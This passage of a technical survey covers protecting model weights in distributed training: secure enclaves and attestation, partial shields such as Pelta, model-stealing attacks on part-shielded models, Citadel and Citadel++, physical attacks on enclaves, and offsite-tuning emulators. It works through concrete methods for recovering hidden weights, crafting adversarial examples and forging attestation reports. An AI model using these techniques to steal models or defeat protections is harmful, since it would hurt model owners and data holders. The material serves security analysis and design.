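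Observing a model's behaviour can only partly replace inspecting it. Outsiders can test its answers to the questions they think of, but studying its internal activations requires access to many stages at once, in a form that stays the same from day to day, which the transforms prevent. A protocol could give an auditor access to every stage, but the auditor could then copy the model, and the participants would have to trust the auditor as contributors to Pluralis-8B trusted the operator.

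The worry that nobody could switch the model off is weaker for the pipelines that exist. Pluralis can refuse to renew a participant's credentials, and it can shut down the first or the last stage. Even without an operator, a pipeline stops if it loses every replica of any one stage. In the example with 32 stages, that means losing eight machines out of 256, and if nobody has kept a copy of that stage, the participants have to train it again. Publicly released weights are harder to withdraw, since anyone may have a complete copy. The worry becomes stronger as a protocol spreads its replicas over more countries and removes the central service, and Avraham and colleagues aim for a protocol that can run without central orchestration.

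## Keeping part of the computation in secure hardware

A split model keeps its secret layers from a participant by running them on another machine. A secure hardware enclave lets the owner run them on the participant's own machine instead. The network then uses its ordinary forward and backward passes, so the gradients need no correction, but the layers' secrecy depends on the hardware.

### What an enclave promises

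The processor reserves a region of memory, called an enclave, that only the code inside it can read. Other programs, including the operating system, can call this code only at fixed entry points, and the processor encrypts whatever the enclave writes to the memory chips. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Many phones have Arm's TrustZone, a smaller protected area.

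A model owner on the other side of the network can't see whether a machine is really running an enclave. Attestation is meant to settle this:

1. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the code and data that the enclave starts with.
2. It signs the hash with a key that only genuine processors should have.
3. The owner checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it has approved.
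4. If they match, the owner sends the key that decrypts the model over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

Attestation therefore proves which program started on genuine hardware, but not that the program is harmless. A program that copies the weights to an open disk has a valid hash too. Attestation also may not cover all the software. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024) point out in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* that the report for a protected virtual machine typically covers only the firmware that starts it. Somebody could replace the operating system that loads next without changing the report.

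### The whole model or a part of it

Putting everything in the enclave is safer, but for years it was too slow for most models. While building Citadel, Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier inside an SGX enclave with 168 megabytes of protected memory. Training took 2.9 times as long as outside with batches of 8 or 16 images, and about 17 times as long with batches of 256, because the larger batches did not fit in the protected memory and the processor had to keep encrypting data and moving it out. The gap is wider when the model outside the enclave runs on a graphics processor. A complete model inside an enclave can then be up to 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023).

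Many designers therefore kept only part of the model in secure hardware and ran the rest on a fast, unprotected processor. How well this protects the model depends on which part is in the secure hardware and what the participant can work out from the rest.

### Pelta: hiding the first layers

Pelta is a partial shield for federated learning, designed to stop a client from using its copy of the model to make adversarial examples. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) gives the example of a client that finds stickers that make the model misread a road sign, then puts them on real signs. TrustZone may offer only 30 megabytes of memory, while current transformers often need more than 500, so Pelta must protect as little as possible.

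It keeps the first layers in the enclave, with their weights, activations and gradients. A training step would go as follows:

1. The client passes an image to the enclave, which runs the first layers and releases their output.
2. The client runs the remaining layers in ordinary memory, computes the loss and works backward to the boundary.
3. The enclave takes the gradient at the boundary, δ, and computes the gradients for the hidden weights.
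4. The enclave sends these weight gradients to the server over a protected channel. It never releases the gradient for the image.

The server receives the same gradients it would without the shield. The shield has to cover the first layers because correct gradients must reach every layer below a hidden one. If it covered only a middle layer, the client could read the gradient just below it and backpropagate from there to the image.

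In the small network of the first section, the enclave would hold W₁. For the input (1, 2), the client sees δ = (−1, 0.5) but needs

W₁ᵀδ = (−0.75, 0.25)

to know how each input affects the loss. With that gradient, it would lower the first input and raise the second. A step of 0.1 in each leads to (0.9, 2.1), where the output drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the loss almost doubles, from 0.125 to 0.245. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step, using only the signs of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit, and APGD also adapts the size of its steps.

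Queyrut and colleagues tested fully trained image classifiers, including vision transformers (ViT) and two families of convolutional networks (ResNet and BiT). They took 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. The attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by about 6% on ImageNet. The table gives the robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classified correctly after the attack.

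| Dataset and model | PGD, no shield | PGD, shield | APGD, no shield | APGD, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10, BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-L/16 | 1.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100, BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-L/16 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 0.0% | 86.5% |
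| ImageNet, BiT-M-R152x4 | 0.0% | 87.1% | 0.0% | 67.1% |

The shield for ViT-L/16 needs an estimated 15.16 megabytes and covers 1.34% of the model. The larger BiT model needs only 322 kilobytes.

They also tested a transformer and a BiT as a pair, with one chosen at random to classify each image. An attack that blends the gradients of both models left the pair with 27.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Shielding both models raised this to 98.8%, about as high as against random noise. Shielding only the transformer raised it to only 49.7%, because the attack then concentrated on the unshielded BiT, whose accuracy fell to 0.3%.

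In these 2023 experiments, Queyrut and colleagues simulated the enclave by withholding the hidden values from the attacking program. They did not measure how much the shield slows federated training. More importantly, their attacker replaced the missing backward step by spreading δ back over the image with random numbers. It did not try to learn what the hidden layers do.

### Replacing the missing backward pass

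Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned against relying on defences that hide gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Hiding a gradient doesn't make the model more robust, because the adversarial examples still exist and the attacker only needs another way to find them. Their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), uses the real layer in the forward pass and the derivative of an approximate layer in the backward pass.

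A crude approximation can be enough. Suppose the client in the small network knows nothing about W₁ and assumes that the layer passes its inputs on unchanged. It then uses δ, (−1, 0.5), as the input gradient. The values are wrong, but FGSM uses only their signs, which are correct, so it produces the same adversarial example as before. This works here because W₁ is close to the identity matrix. With a real model, the client could instead train a substitute for the hidden layers.

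Queyrut and colleagues give two reasons why BPDA should be difficult against Pelta. The client has little time before the next round makes its copy of the model obsolete, and they assume it has no prior knowledge of the first layers' weights. They add that training a substitute becomes harder as the shield covers more of the model, until the attacker would need as much computing power as the whole federation.

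The last argument is weak when the shield covers only 1.34% of the model. The assumption about prior knowledge is also doubtful when the owner starts from a public model, as Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the owner train its own first layers, and they leave attacks that use a public model or a trained substitute to future work. Time may not protect the model for long either, because early layers usually change little during fine-tuning, so an old substitute may still work.

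The published design suggests that, in some of the tested models, the client may be able to recover the shielded weights without training anything. The next layer runs outside the enclave, so the client can read the enclave's output. If the enclave held only W₁ in the small network, it would return (1, 0.5), the first column of W₁, for the input (1, 0), and the second column for (0, 1). The shielded part of the vision transformers is almost as simple. It cuts the image into patches, multiplies each patch by the same matrix, and adds learned numbers that do not depend on the image.

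The client can find the added numbers with a blank image. To get the matrix, it must then test 768 inputs, one for each colour value in a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches, and each can test a different input, so four more images are enough. The client can then multiply δ by the recovered matrix to get the exact input gradient.

Queyrut and colleagues argue that the client cannot recover the hidden quantities with certainty, because the shield covers either two learned operations or one irreversible operation. For BiT, they count weight standardisation as the irreversible operation. Standardisation may hide the stored weights, but the client only needs the combined effect on the image, which is still linear. Shielding more layers, including nonlinear ones, would make this effect harder to calculate but would require more protected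 memory.

Finally, a client can estimate gradients from outputs alone. Raising the first input of the small network from 1 to 1.01 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.515, which gives a slope of 1.5. Images have too many pixels to test conveniently one by one, but other attacks of this kind need fewer queries, and Queyrut and colleagues say that Pelta does not protect against them. Pelta's robust accuracy was measured against only one weak substitute for the backward pass, so the unshielded columns of the table are a safer guide to what a determined client could achieve.

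### Stealing a part-shielded model

Other partial shields are meant to protect the model's function. Zhang, Gong and colleagues sorted them into five types and attacked one system of each. In their experiments, the owner had fine-tuned a public image classifier on private data and installed it on a user's device. The device returned only labels, and the number the attacker could request was less than 1% of the size of the training set.

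The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture, copies in whatever weights the shield leaves exposed, and trains the resulting model on the labels. The table shows how accurate the stolen copies of ResNet18 were.

| What the enclave protects | System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 95.91% | 81.63% |
| Last layer | DarkneTZ | 87.55% | 70.11% |
| First four layers | Serdab | 93.94% | 78.01% |
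| Largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 89.92% | 74.84% |
| Random 20% of layers | SOTER | 92.61% | 79.28% |
| Nonlinear layers, with the other weights disguised | ShadowNet | 91.58% | 78.51% |
| Whole model | – | 19.88% | 15.41% |

The copy made from the layers Serdab leaves exposed retained 98% of the original's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96% on CIFAR-100. Pelta also covers only the first layers, so it probably does not protect the model's function either. Across three architectures and four datasets, the stolen copies were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as those made when the enclave protected the whole model. The accuracy in the last row is low partly because the attacker made few queries, and an attacker who made more could do better.

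Shielding more of the model reduces theft, but the owner cannot easily tell how much to shield. Zhang, Gong and colleagues measured how much of the computation in AlexNet, an older image classifier, had to run in the enclave to bring theft down to the level of the fully shielded model. For the two CIFAR datasets, all of it did. For two other datasets, 39.44% was enough when they shielded the layers nearest the output. They could not predict this share without running the attack.

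They trace the weakness to the order of the steps. If the owner trains the model before dividing it, training on private data has already changed every layer, including the exposed ones. Their system, TEESlice, divides the model before training. A public model stays outside the enclave and is never trained on private data, while small trainable additions, called slices, run inside it. Copies of ResNet18 stolen under this protection were 31.40% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 10.90% on CIFAR-100. TEESlice needed less than a tenth of the protected computation that older shields would need for similar security.

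### Disguising the weights outside the enclave

ShadowNet is attractive because it leaves nearly all the heavy arithmetic on the fast graphics processor. The enclave disguises a layer's weights with secret operations, the graphics processor multiplies with the disguised weights, and the enclave then undoes the disguise in the result. However, Zhang, Gong and colleagues recovered 95% of the disguised weights by comparing them with a public model.

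A small example shows how a public relative of the model helps an attacker. Suppose a public model has a layer with rows [1, 0.1] and [0.4, 0.5], and fine-tuning has changed them to [1, 0] and [0.5, 0.5]. The enclave swaps the rows and multiplies them by 4 and 3, so the attacker sees [2, 2] and [3, 0]. Scaling doesn't change a row's direction, so the attacker can still match rows by cosine similarity. For [2, 2], it is 0.99 with the second public row and 0.77 with the first, so the attacker matches it to the second. The attacker then compares the lengths of the two matched rows to estimate a scaling factor of 4.4, and divides by it to get [0.45, 0.45], which is close to the private row [0.5, 0.5].

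ArrowMatch, from Wang, Dong and colleagues' *Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security 2025), applies this principle to language models. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes ArrowMatch as specific to disguises that use reordering and scaling. The hidden scaling in perturbed copies is a disguise of the same kind, and a client could also compare those copies with a public model.

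The ArrowCloak defence changes the directions of the weights by adding a shared secret vector, then reorders them. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke ArrowCloak by exploiting the disguise's low-rank structure, which means that the added secret affects only a few directions in the weight matrix. *Understanding the Security Boundary* derives a common mathematical form for the disguises that designers can build from the usual operations, gives a systematic attack on that form, and proposes two new operations to block the attack. An owner considering such a disguise in late 2026 should treat its resistance to known attacks as weak evidence that it will resist future ones.

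All these attacks target finished models that make predictions. A participant in training sees the same exposed weights and usually more, including the activations and gradients at the boundary, so a partial shield that fails during prediction will generally fail during training too.

TEESlice's success carries over less well, because its results assume that the attacker sees only labels, whereas a client that computes the loss needs much richer outputs. If the model is trained from scratch, the attacker loses one advantage, since there is no related public model to compare it with. But a participant has its own training records, and in Li and colleagues' split-learning experiments, such records were enough to replace five missing layers.

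### Citadel: shielding everything

Citadel runs the whole computation in enclaves on machines rented from a cloud company. The data owners might be hospitals, and the model owner a technology firm. Each side distrusts the other and the cloud company.

The hospitals want to read all the code that touches their records, because it could copy them, while the firm wants to keep its training method private. If all the code ran in one enclave, only one side could get what it wants. Zhang and colleagues solve this by dividing the code. The data-handling code runs the forward and backward pass in an enclave for each hospital. The model-updating code, which contains the optimizer and the rest of the training method, runs in a separate enclave.

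The hospitals can inspect the data-handling code, but it contains only placeholders for the weights and settings. The enclave loads the real values after attestation. It computes the gradient, adds a mask from a third kind of enclave, and sends the result to the updating code. The masks add up to zero, as in secure aggregation, so the updating code can recover only the sum of the gradients. It then updates the model and encrypts it for the next round.

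| Party | Can read | Should not be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Its own records and the data-handling code | Weights, settings, updating code, others' records |
| Model owner | Updating code, summed gradients, finished model | Records and individual gradients |
| Cloud company | Encrypted files and traffic | Records, weights and gradients |

The gradients are exact except for tiny rounding errors from adding and removing the masks. Unlike perturbed copies and transforms between stages, the method works with any loss function, optimizer and number of layers.

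Zhang and colleagues tested four small models, with between 9,600 and 15.9 million weights, on up to 32 data-handling enclaves. Training took 1.09 to 1.73 times as long as running the same code outside enclaves. The slowdown was greatest for the largest model on the most enclaves, because that setup used the most protected memory. With 32 data-handling enclaves, the system processed 4.7 to 19.6 times as much data in the same time as it did with everything in one enclave.

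One gap is that the model owner could design a model that memorises records and then read them from the finished weights, even though all the visible data-handling code is harmless. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a neutral party check the model or keeping the model in an enclave after training.

### Citadel++: running code that nobody may inspect

Chen and colleagues closed much of this gap in Citadel++ (December 2024, revised April 2025), which allows the data-handling code to be secret too. The hospitals instead inspect the code of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the secret program can do. The program has no network access and receives only the records for the current iteration. The sandbox gives it a fresh process and file system each time, so it cannot collect records across iterations. Its output must also pass through a privacy barrier.

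The barrier uses differential privacy, which limits how much one record can influence what others see. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, the training procedure M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where small values of ε and δ (here not a gradient) mean strong privacy. Citadel++ achieves this by clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, and by adding random noise in proportion to C. The masks no longer add up to zero but to the noise. For example, two hospitals might have gradients of 0.3 and 0.2 and receive masks of 5.1 and −5. The updating code sees 5.4 and −4.8, which add up to 0.6, although the true total is 0.5.

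The noise also protects a hospital if its partners reveal their gradients to the model owner. Suppose the first hospital reveals that its gradient was 0.3. The owner can subtract this from the total and get 0.3 for the second hospital, but that figure is the hospital's true gradient of 0.2 plus the full noise of 0.1.

Citadel++ therefore gives up correct gradient flow to protect the records. It also uses a technique that protects each iteration's gradients more strongly during training, while keeping the finished model's accuracy and privacy about the same. The barrier adds more noise than necessary in one iteration and subtracts a share λ of it in the next. If ξₜ is the noise drawn in iteration t, the noise added in iteration t + 1 is ξₜ₊₁ − λξₜ. Over many iterations, the total added noise is close to (1 − λ) times the sum of all the draws. With λ = 0.7, the barrier can draw about 3.3 times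 the usual noise in each iteration and end with about the usual total.

Training can also fail if gradients are clipped too little, because a higher clipping limit requires more noise. This happened in one experiment on MNIST with a limit that left at least 75% of the gradients at full length. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained language model, RoBERTa-base, because large models trained from scratch lose accuracy under differential privacy. That model and two small image classifiers matched or approached the accuracy of training without noise.

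They also extended the attestation. The firmware that the processor measures contains hashes of the operating system's core files and won't start files that have been altered. A policy, which users can check in the same report, disables remote logins and lists the program images that are allowed to run. Without these additions, the service operator could attest a machine running the expected software and then log in to it.

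At a batch size of 64, the sandbox added 44.3% overhead for the tiny MNIST model, 8.8% for the CIFAR-10 model and 3.6% for RoBERTa-base. The relative overhead is lower for larger models because computing gradients takes up more of their training time. On ordinary processors, Citadel++ was 7 to 543 times faster than Pencil, a system that relies on cryptography instead of enclaves.

### Enclaves on graphics processors

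Zhang and colleagues noted in their 2021 Citadel paper that graphics processors did not support trusted computing. Nvidia's H100 does, and a protected virtual machine can include the chip in its enclave. The memory limits that led to Pelta and the other partial shields therefore matter much less in a data centre, though they still matter on phones and other small devices.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on one H100 graphics processor in its protected mode. Compared with 12 virtual processor cores, the H100 computed gradients about 16 times faster (93.9% less time) and updated the model about 32 times faster (96.9% less time). This comparison measures the benefit of using a graphics processor, but an owner also needs to know how much the protected mode slows training.

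That slowdown depends largely on how much data the job moves. The arithmetic inside the graphics processor can run as usual, but the machine must encrypt data passing between it and the main processor. Fine-tuning on one chip that holds the weights throughout moves little besides small batches of text. Citadel++ has much more to encrypt, because in each iteration it loads an updated model into every data-handling enclave and sends a full set of gradients out. Training on several graphics processors also moves data between them. A designer should run the planned job with the protection on and off, using the same number of chips as the real run, because a figure for answering queries on one chip could greatly understate the slowdown.

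### When the insider owns the machine

Enclaves protect well against other software on the machine, but someone with physical access can attack them in other ways. The memory chips sit outside the processor, and the machine's owner can place a device between the two. VoltPillager, a 2021 attack on SGX, disturbed the processor's supply voltage to cause errors inside the enclave. BadRAM, presented in 2025, manipulated a memory module so that two addresses referred to the same location, which bypasses the processor's control over who may read it.

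The TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, worked against current server processors from Intel and AMD. Its discoverers recorded the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. Encrypting the same value at the same address always produced the same result, and they used these repetitions to recover secret keys.

These included attestation keys, whose exposure does wider damage than the leak of one model. An attacker who has such a key can sign a report about an enclave that does not exist. The owner checks the signature, finds the expected hash, and sends the model's decryption key to an ordinary program that the attacker controls. Protected graphics processors are also vulnerable because they depend on the attested machine they are connected to.

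Chip manufacturers generally exclude such physical attacks from their enclaves' security guarantees, and the systems in this section exclude them too. Queyrut and colleagues assume that the enclave cannot be breached. Chen and colleagues assume that the hardware's guarantees hold, although they mention known side-channel attacks.

This assumption is easier to defend for Citadel, whose participants send encrypted data to a cloud company and never touch the machines. An attacker would have to bribe an employee or get into the data centre, and the company has a reputation to lose. Pelta's client, however, owns the device that contains the enclave, so it can open the device in private, spend weeks attacking it, and replace it if something breaks. The same is true of a volunteer in a pipeline or a hospital that runs a vendor's model in its own server room.

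The owner should therefore check who can physically reach each enclave, as well as whether attestation succeeds. If the owner rents machines from a cloud company, it can choose to accept reports only from machines that the company confirms are in the company's data centres, which makes a key stolen from a computer elsewhere useless. Hosting the enclave on the vendor's premises would protect the model but give the vendor physical access to the customer's records, so a third party is usually the better host.

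The model is also harder to protect when more enclaves hold a copy. In Citadel, every data-handling enclave decrypts the complete model. If 32 hospitals each ran an enclave on their own hardware, one successful attack would reveal the whole model, so it would be only as safe as the least trustworthy server room. An owner who cannot avoid this arrangement could give each enclave only some of the layers, or use a less valuable model.

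## Giving participants a smaller substitute model

A vendor that cannot trust its customer's hardware can give the customer a less valuable model to train with. For example, a hospital can tune a few layers of the vendor's model on its own machines, using a smaller substitute for the rest, and return only those layers. The hospital can then train on its patient records without sharing them with the vendor or receiving the full model. However, the gradients computed with the substitute are only approximately right.

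### Offsite-tuning step by step

Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, proposed the following procedure:

1. The vendor picks a few layers for the customer to train, usually the first two and the last two of a transformer. These are the adapter.
2. The vendor compresses the layers in between into an emulator. The simplest way is to keep some of them at regular intervals, always including the first and the last, and drop the others.
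3. If it has the computing power, the vendor distils the emulator, training it on general text to reproduce the outputs of the layers it replaces.
4. The customer joins the adapter to the emulator and trains the adapter on its records. The emulator stays frozen, but gradients pass through it.
5. The customer returns the adapter, and the vendor plugs it into the full model in place of the original four layers.

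Xiao and colleagues reduced the 44 middle layers of GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, to 16, so the customer trained a 20-layer model. Transformers can still work with layers missing because their skip connections give the layer after a missing one close to its usual input.

Xiao and colleagues also tried making emulators by removing individual weights or storing weights at lower precision. These emulators performed almost as well as the full model, so sharing them would give participants most of the ability the owner wants to protect.

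The customer also saves computing power. It can combine the method with LoRA, which trains two thin matrices beside each frozen weight matrix and adds their product to it. With this combination, GPT2-XL trained on one graphics processor at 6,257 tokens per second and used 7.2 gigabytes of memory. With LoRA on the full model, it trained at 1,992 tokens per second and used 17.1 gigabytes.

### What a wrong slope does to the adapter

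Suppose the lower adapter multiplies its input x by a single weight a, the middle layers apply a function E, and the upper adapter passes the result on unchanged. The output is E(ax). With squared error, the chain rule gives

gradient for a = (output − target) × E′(ax) × x

where E′ is the slope of E. The customer has only the emulator E\*, so it computes both the output and the slope from E\*. Take x = 1, a = 1, a target of 3 and the true middle E(h) = 2h. The table compares one training step with the true middle and with three possible emulators.

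| Middle layers | Output | Slope | Gradient for a | New a, η = 0.1 | Full model's output with new a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2h | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Emulator, h + 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Emulator, 3 − h | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Emulator, h | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The first two emulators return the right output for this input, but one halves the update and the other reverses it. Distillation in step 3 minimises the average of ‖E\*(h) − E(h)‖², which measures only the difference in outputs, so it improves the slopes only indirectly, by matching outputs at many neighbouring inputs. The last emulator has the wrong output and the wrong slope, but the errors cancel and the gradient is right.

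Training longer does not correct for an emulator's wrong slope. With the emulator h + 1, the customer trains until a = 2, where the emulator's output reaches the target of 3. The full model then outputs 4, which is as far from the target as its initial output of 2. Without at least a few test examples that the customer is willing to share, neither party can detect this error, because the customer sees only the emulator's results and the vendor has no records to test with.

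The upper adapter's gradient never passes through the emulator, so the emulator's slope does not affect the adapter's training. The adapter is still trained on the emulator's activations, which differ from those it will receive in the full model.

### Accuracy of the emulator and the full model

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success. The full model with the tuned adapter should beat the untuned full model, or the tuning was pointless. It should also beat the emulator with the same adapter, or the customer has no reason to return for the full model. And it should perform nearly as well as the full model after ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the average accuracy on eight question-answering tests and the perplexity (lower is better) on WikiText, a set of encyclopedia articles. Both emulators were distilled.

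| Model | GPT2-XL, accuracy | GPT2-XL, perplexity | OPT-1.3B, accuracy | OPT-1.3B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, untuned | 41.9% | 20.44 | 42.5% | 31.48 |
| Emulator, tuned adapter | 45.4% | 17.64 | 46.6% | 15.54 |
| Full model, tuned adapter | 48.3% | 14.94 | 49.0% | 13.15 |
| Full model, ordinary fine-tuning | 49.9% | 13.58 | 49.9% | 12.52 |

The plugged-in adapter achieves 80% of ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy gain for GPT2-XL and 88% for OPT-1.3B. Some of the shortfall comes from training only four layers rather than from wrong gradients. To separate the two causes, a designer should also tune the same four layers inside the real model, on data the vendor is allowed to use.

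The second condition also holds, but by less than three percentage points. The tuned emulator is better at the customer's task than the vendor's untuned model, and the customer can keep it without paying. On some tests, the full model is only slightly better than the emulator. For example, GPT2-XL answered 19.9% of the WebQuestions correctly with the tuned adapter, and its emulator answered 18.9%.

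With image classifiers, the gap between the emulator and the full model nearly disappears. The emulator of EVA, a vision model with a billion weights, reached 99.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.63% for the full model with the same adapter. On CIFAR-100, the emulator reached 93.31% and the full model 94.21%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the small gap to the similar performance of small and large vision models on these datasets. A vendor therefore cannot judge an emulator without knowing how hard the customer's task is.

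A customer that wants to use the full model must send its queries to the vendor, because the vendor keeps the middle layers. Offsite-tuning protects the hospital's training records but not the records it later asks about, and Xiao and colleagues leave protecting those to other methods.

### A closer emulator is worth more to a thief

The vendor decides how closely the emulator should imitate the middle layers. The WikiText perplexities below show the effect of distillation when the number of layers stays the same.

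| Emulator | Emulator, tuned adapter | Full model, tuned adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, layers dropped | 30.48 | 19.69 | 10.79 |
| GPT2-XL, then distilled | 17.64 | 14.94 | 2.70 |
| OPT-1.3B, layers dropped | 18.44 | 14.63 | 3.81 |
| OPT-1.3B, then distilled | 15.54 | 13.15 | 2.39 |

Distillation improved the full model's result, but it improved the emulator's more. For GPT2-XL, it removed three quarters of the gap between the two. Xiao and colleagues still consider the model's privacy well preserved because a gap remains.

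An emulator with the right slope at every input would equal the original middle layers up to a constant, so in principle the vendor cannot have both perfect gradients and a worthless emulator. But the gradients only have to be right near the customer's data, and the example above shows that errors in the output and the slope can cancel. Later methods try to exploit this leeway.

### Choosing what to compress

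*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) first measures how much each layer matters. It repeatedly replaces half of the layers with small trainable networks, called harmonizers, and compares the loss of several such mixtures. Layers that remain in the better mixtures get higher importance scores. The most important layers become the adapter, and harmonizers replace the least important ones, by default a quarter of all layers.

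The second step, rank compression, deliberately makes the emulator worse. It approximates each attention matrix by a product of two thinner ones, which discards the finer detail. Yao and colleagues do not compress the feed-forward blocks, because compressing them as well hurt the results of both the emulator and the full model. For GPT2-XL, rank compression lowered the tuned emulator's score from 48.5% to 45.0%, but the score of the full model with the adapter only from 50.1% to 49.3%. On the larger LLaMA-7B, the full model's score dropped more, from 61.2% to 58.2%.

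The vendor also has to consider which weights it discloses. A ScaleOT customer receives the most important layers unmodified, because those are the layers the customer trains.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, choose the compression directly for its effect on gradients. They treat compression as a change δ in the weights and give each possible change a score:

score(δ) = ‖Hδ‖₁ − λ g·δ

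Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Hδ estimates how much the gradient will change, and g·δ estimates how much the loss will rise. The vendor wants a small change in the gradient and a large rise in the loss, so it looks for low scores. λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose two cuts would each raise the loss by 0.06, but one changes the gradient by 0.02 and the other by 0.4. With λ = 1, their scores are −0.04 and 0.34, so the vendor makes the first cut.

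The vendor uses the score to choose which components of the attention matrices and which hidden units of the feed-forward blocks to keep. It doesn't have the customer's records, so it computes g and H from other data. Yao and colleagues used 1,500 examples from three other question-answering datasets, which worked better than encyclopedia text. The vendor therefore needs some idea of the customer's task.

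The table compares the methods on OPT-1.3B, again as averages over the eight tests. The CRaSh method (*CRaSh*, 2023) groups similar layers, removes some and repeats the remaining ones in their place.

| Method | Emulator, tuned adapter | Full model, tuned adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers dropped, no distillation | 43.2% | 46.5% | 3.3 |
| Offsite-tuning with distillation | 46.6% | 49.0% | 2.4 |
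| CRaSh | 43.6% | 48.4% | 4.8 |
| ScaleOT | 46.2% | 49.9% | 3.7 |
| GradOT | 45.0% | 49.8% | 4.8 |

ScaleOT and GradOT nearly match the 49.9% of ordinary fine-tuning and leave a wider gap between the full model and the emulator than distillation does. The gap also grows with model size. On LLaMA-7B, both methods reached 58.2% in the full model, while the tuned emulators reached 49.8% with ScaleOT and 52.1% with GradOT. The untuned full model scored 49.8%, so the customer still keeps an emulator that scores at least as high as the vendor's unadapted model.

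GradOT's main advantage is that it prepares emulators quickly. Preparing one for OPT-1.3B took about 10 minutes, compared with 5 hours for ScaleOT and 60 hours for distillation. For LLaMA-7B, GradOT took less than two hours, compared with 57 hours for ScaleOT.

The evidence that the score itself preserves gradients is weaker. The derivation assumes small changes, but the emulator of OPT-1.3B keeps only 60% of the weights in the middle layers. Yao and colleagues also infer the benefit from final accuracies, which are mixed. When they compressed the attention matrices without the score, the gap on OpenBookQA fell from 3.8 points to −0.2. But on ARC-Challenge, the full model did slightly better without the score (28.9% against 27.6%), and the gap was slightly wider. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so chance can easily move a result by two points. A vendor can check the gradients directly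 by running the same public examples through the full model and the emulator and comparing the adapter's gradients.

### Many clients and a moving emulator

With many customers, the vendor can average their adapters, as a server does in federated learning. But every round changes the adapter, so an emulator that imitated the middle layers well at the start may imitate them less well later. *FedBiOT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore alternates between updating the adapter and updating the emulator.

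The clients train the adapter with the emulator frozen, under a penalty that keeps the adapter close to the version they received. The server averages the adapters, then trains the emulator on public data to match both the activations of the original middle layers and the final output of the full model with the new adapter. The adapter is only the last two or four layers, so no gradient has to pass backward through the emulator. The clients can also take many steps between rounds (30 in the experiments), which they can't do in federated learning with perturbed copies of the model.

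Wu and colleagues tested the method with LLaMA-2-7B on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the training examples divided evenly among three clients. The untuned model solved 13.42% of the test problems when its prompt included worked examples.

| Method | Emulator, a fifth of layers dropped | Full model, a fifth dropped | Full model, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning, one client with all data | 3.03% | 9.93% | 7.58% |
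| Offsite-tuning, federated | 2.43% | 10.16% | 7.51% |
| FedBiOT, four adapter layers | 3.41% | 15.23% | 14.03% |

Plain offsite-tuning left the model worse than before, so it failed the first of the three conditions. FedBiOT improved the model by less than two points. The emulators were nearly useless for mathematics, which is good for secrecy but also shows how poorly an emulator can support training when the task needs the model's full depth. FedBiOT's advantage was clearer in programming, where each of nine clients had examples in a different language. With half of the emulator's layers dropped and two adapter layers, the full model solved 13.29% of the Python problems at the first attempt after FedBiOT, compared with 8.75% after plain offsite-tuning.

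Wu and colleagues argue that their method discloses less of the original model because the server has altered the emulator's weights. This protection may be weak, because in the published algorithm the server sends its later adjustments as separate LoRA matrices, which a client can leave out to recover the starting emulator. If the server also used LoRA for the first alignment and did not merge the result, that emulator consists of the vendor's original layers.

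### Can the customer rebuild the full model?

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the emulator and adapter leak nothing, and they leave attempts to reconstruct the full model to future research. No such attempt seems to have been published as of October 2026. The secrecy an emulator provides therefore rests on its poor accuracy rather than on a proof.

The published gaps also depend on the customer cooperating. The experiments train only the adapter and keep the emulator frozen, but a customer could train every layer it has received and add new layers where the vendor dropped some. Skip connections make adding layers easy, because a new layer can start by adding zero to its input, which leaves the emulator's behaviour unchanged until training improves it.

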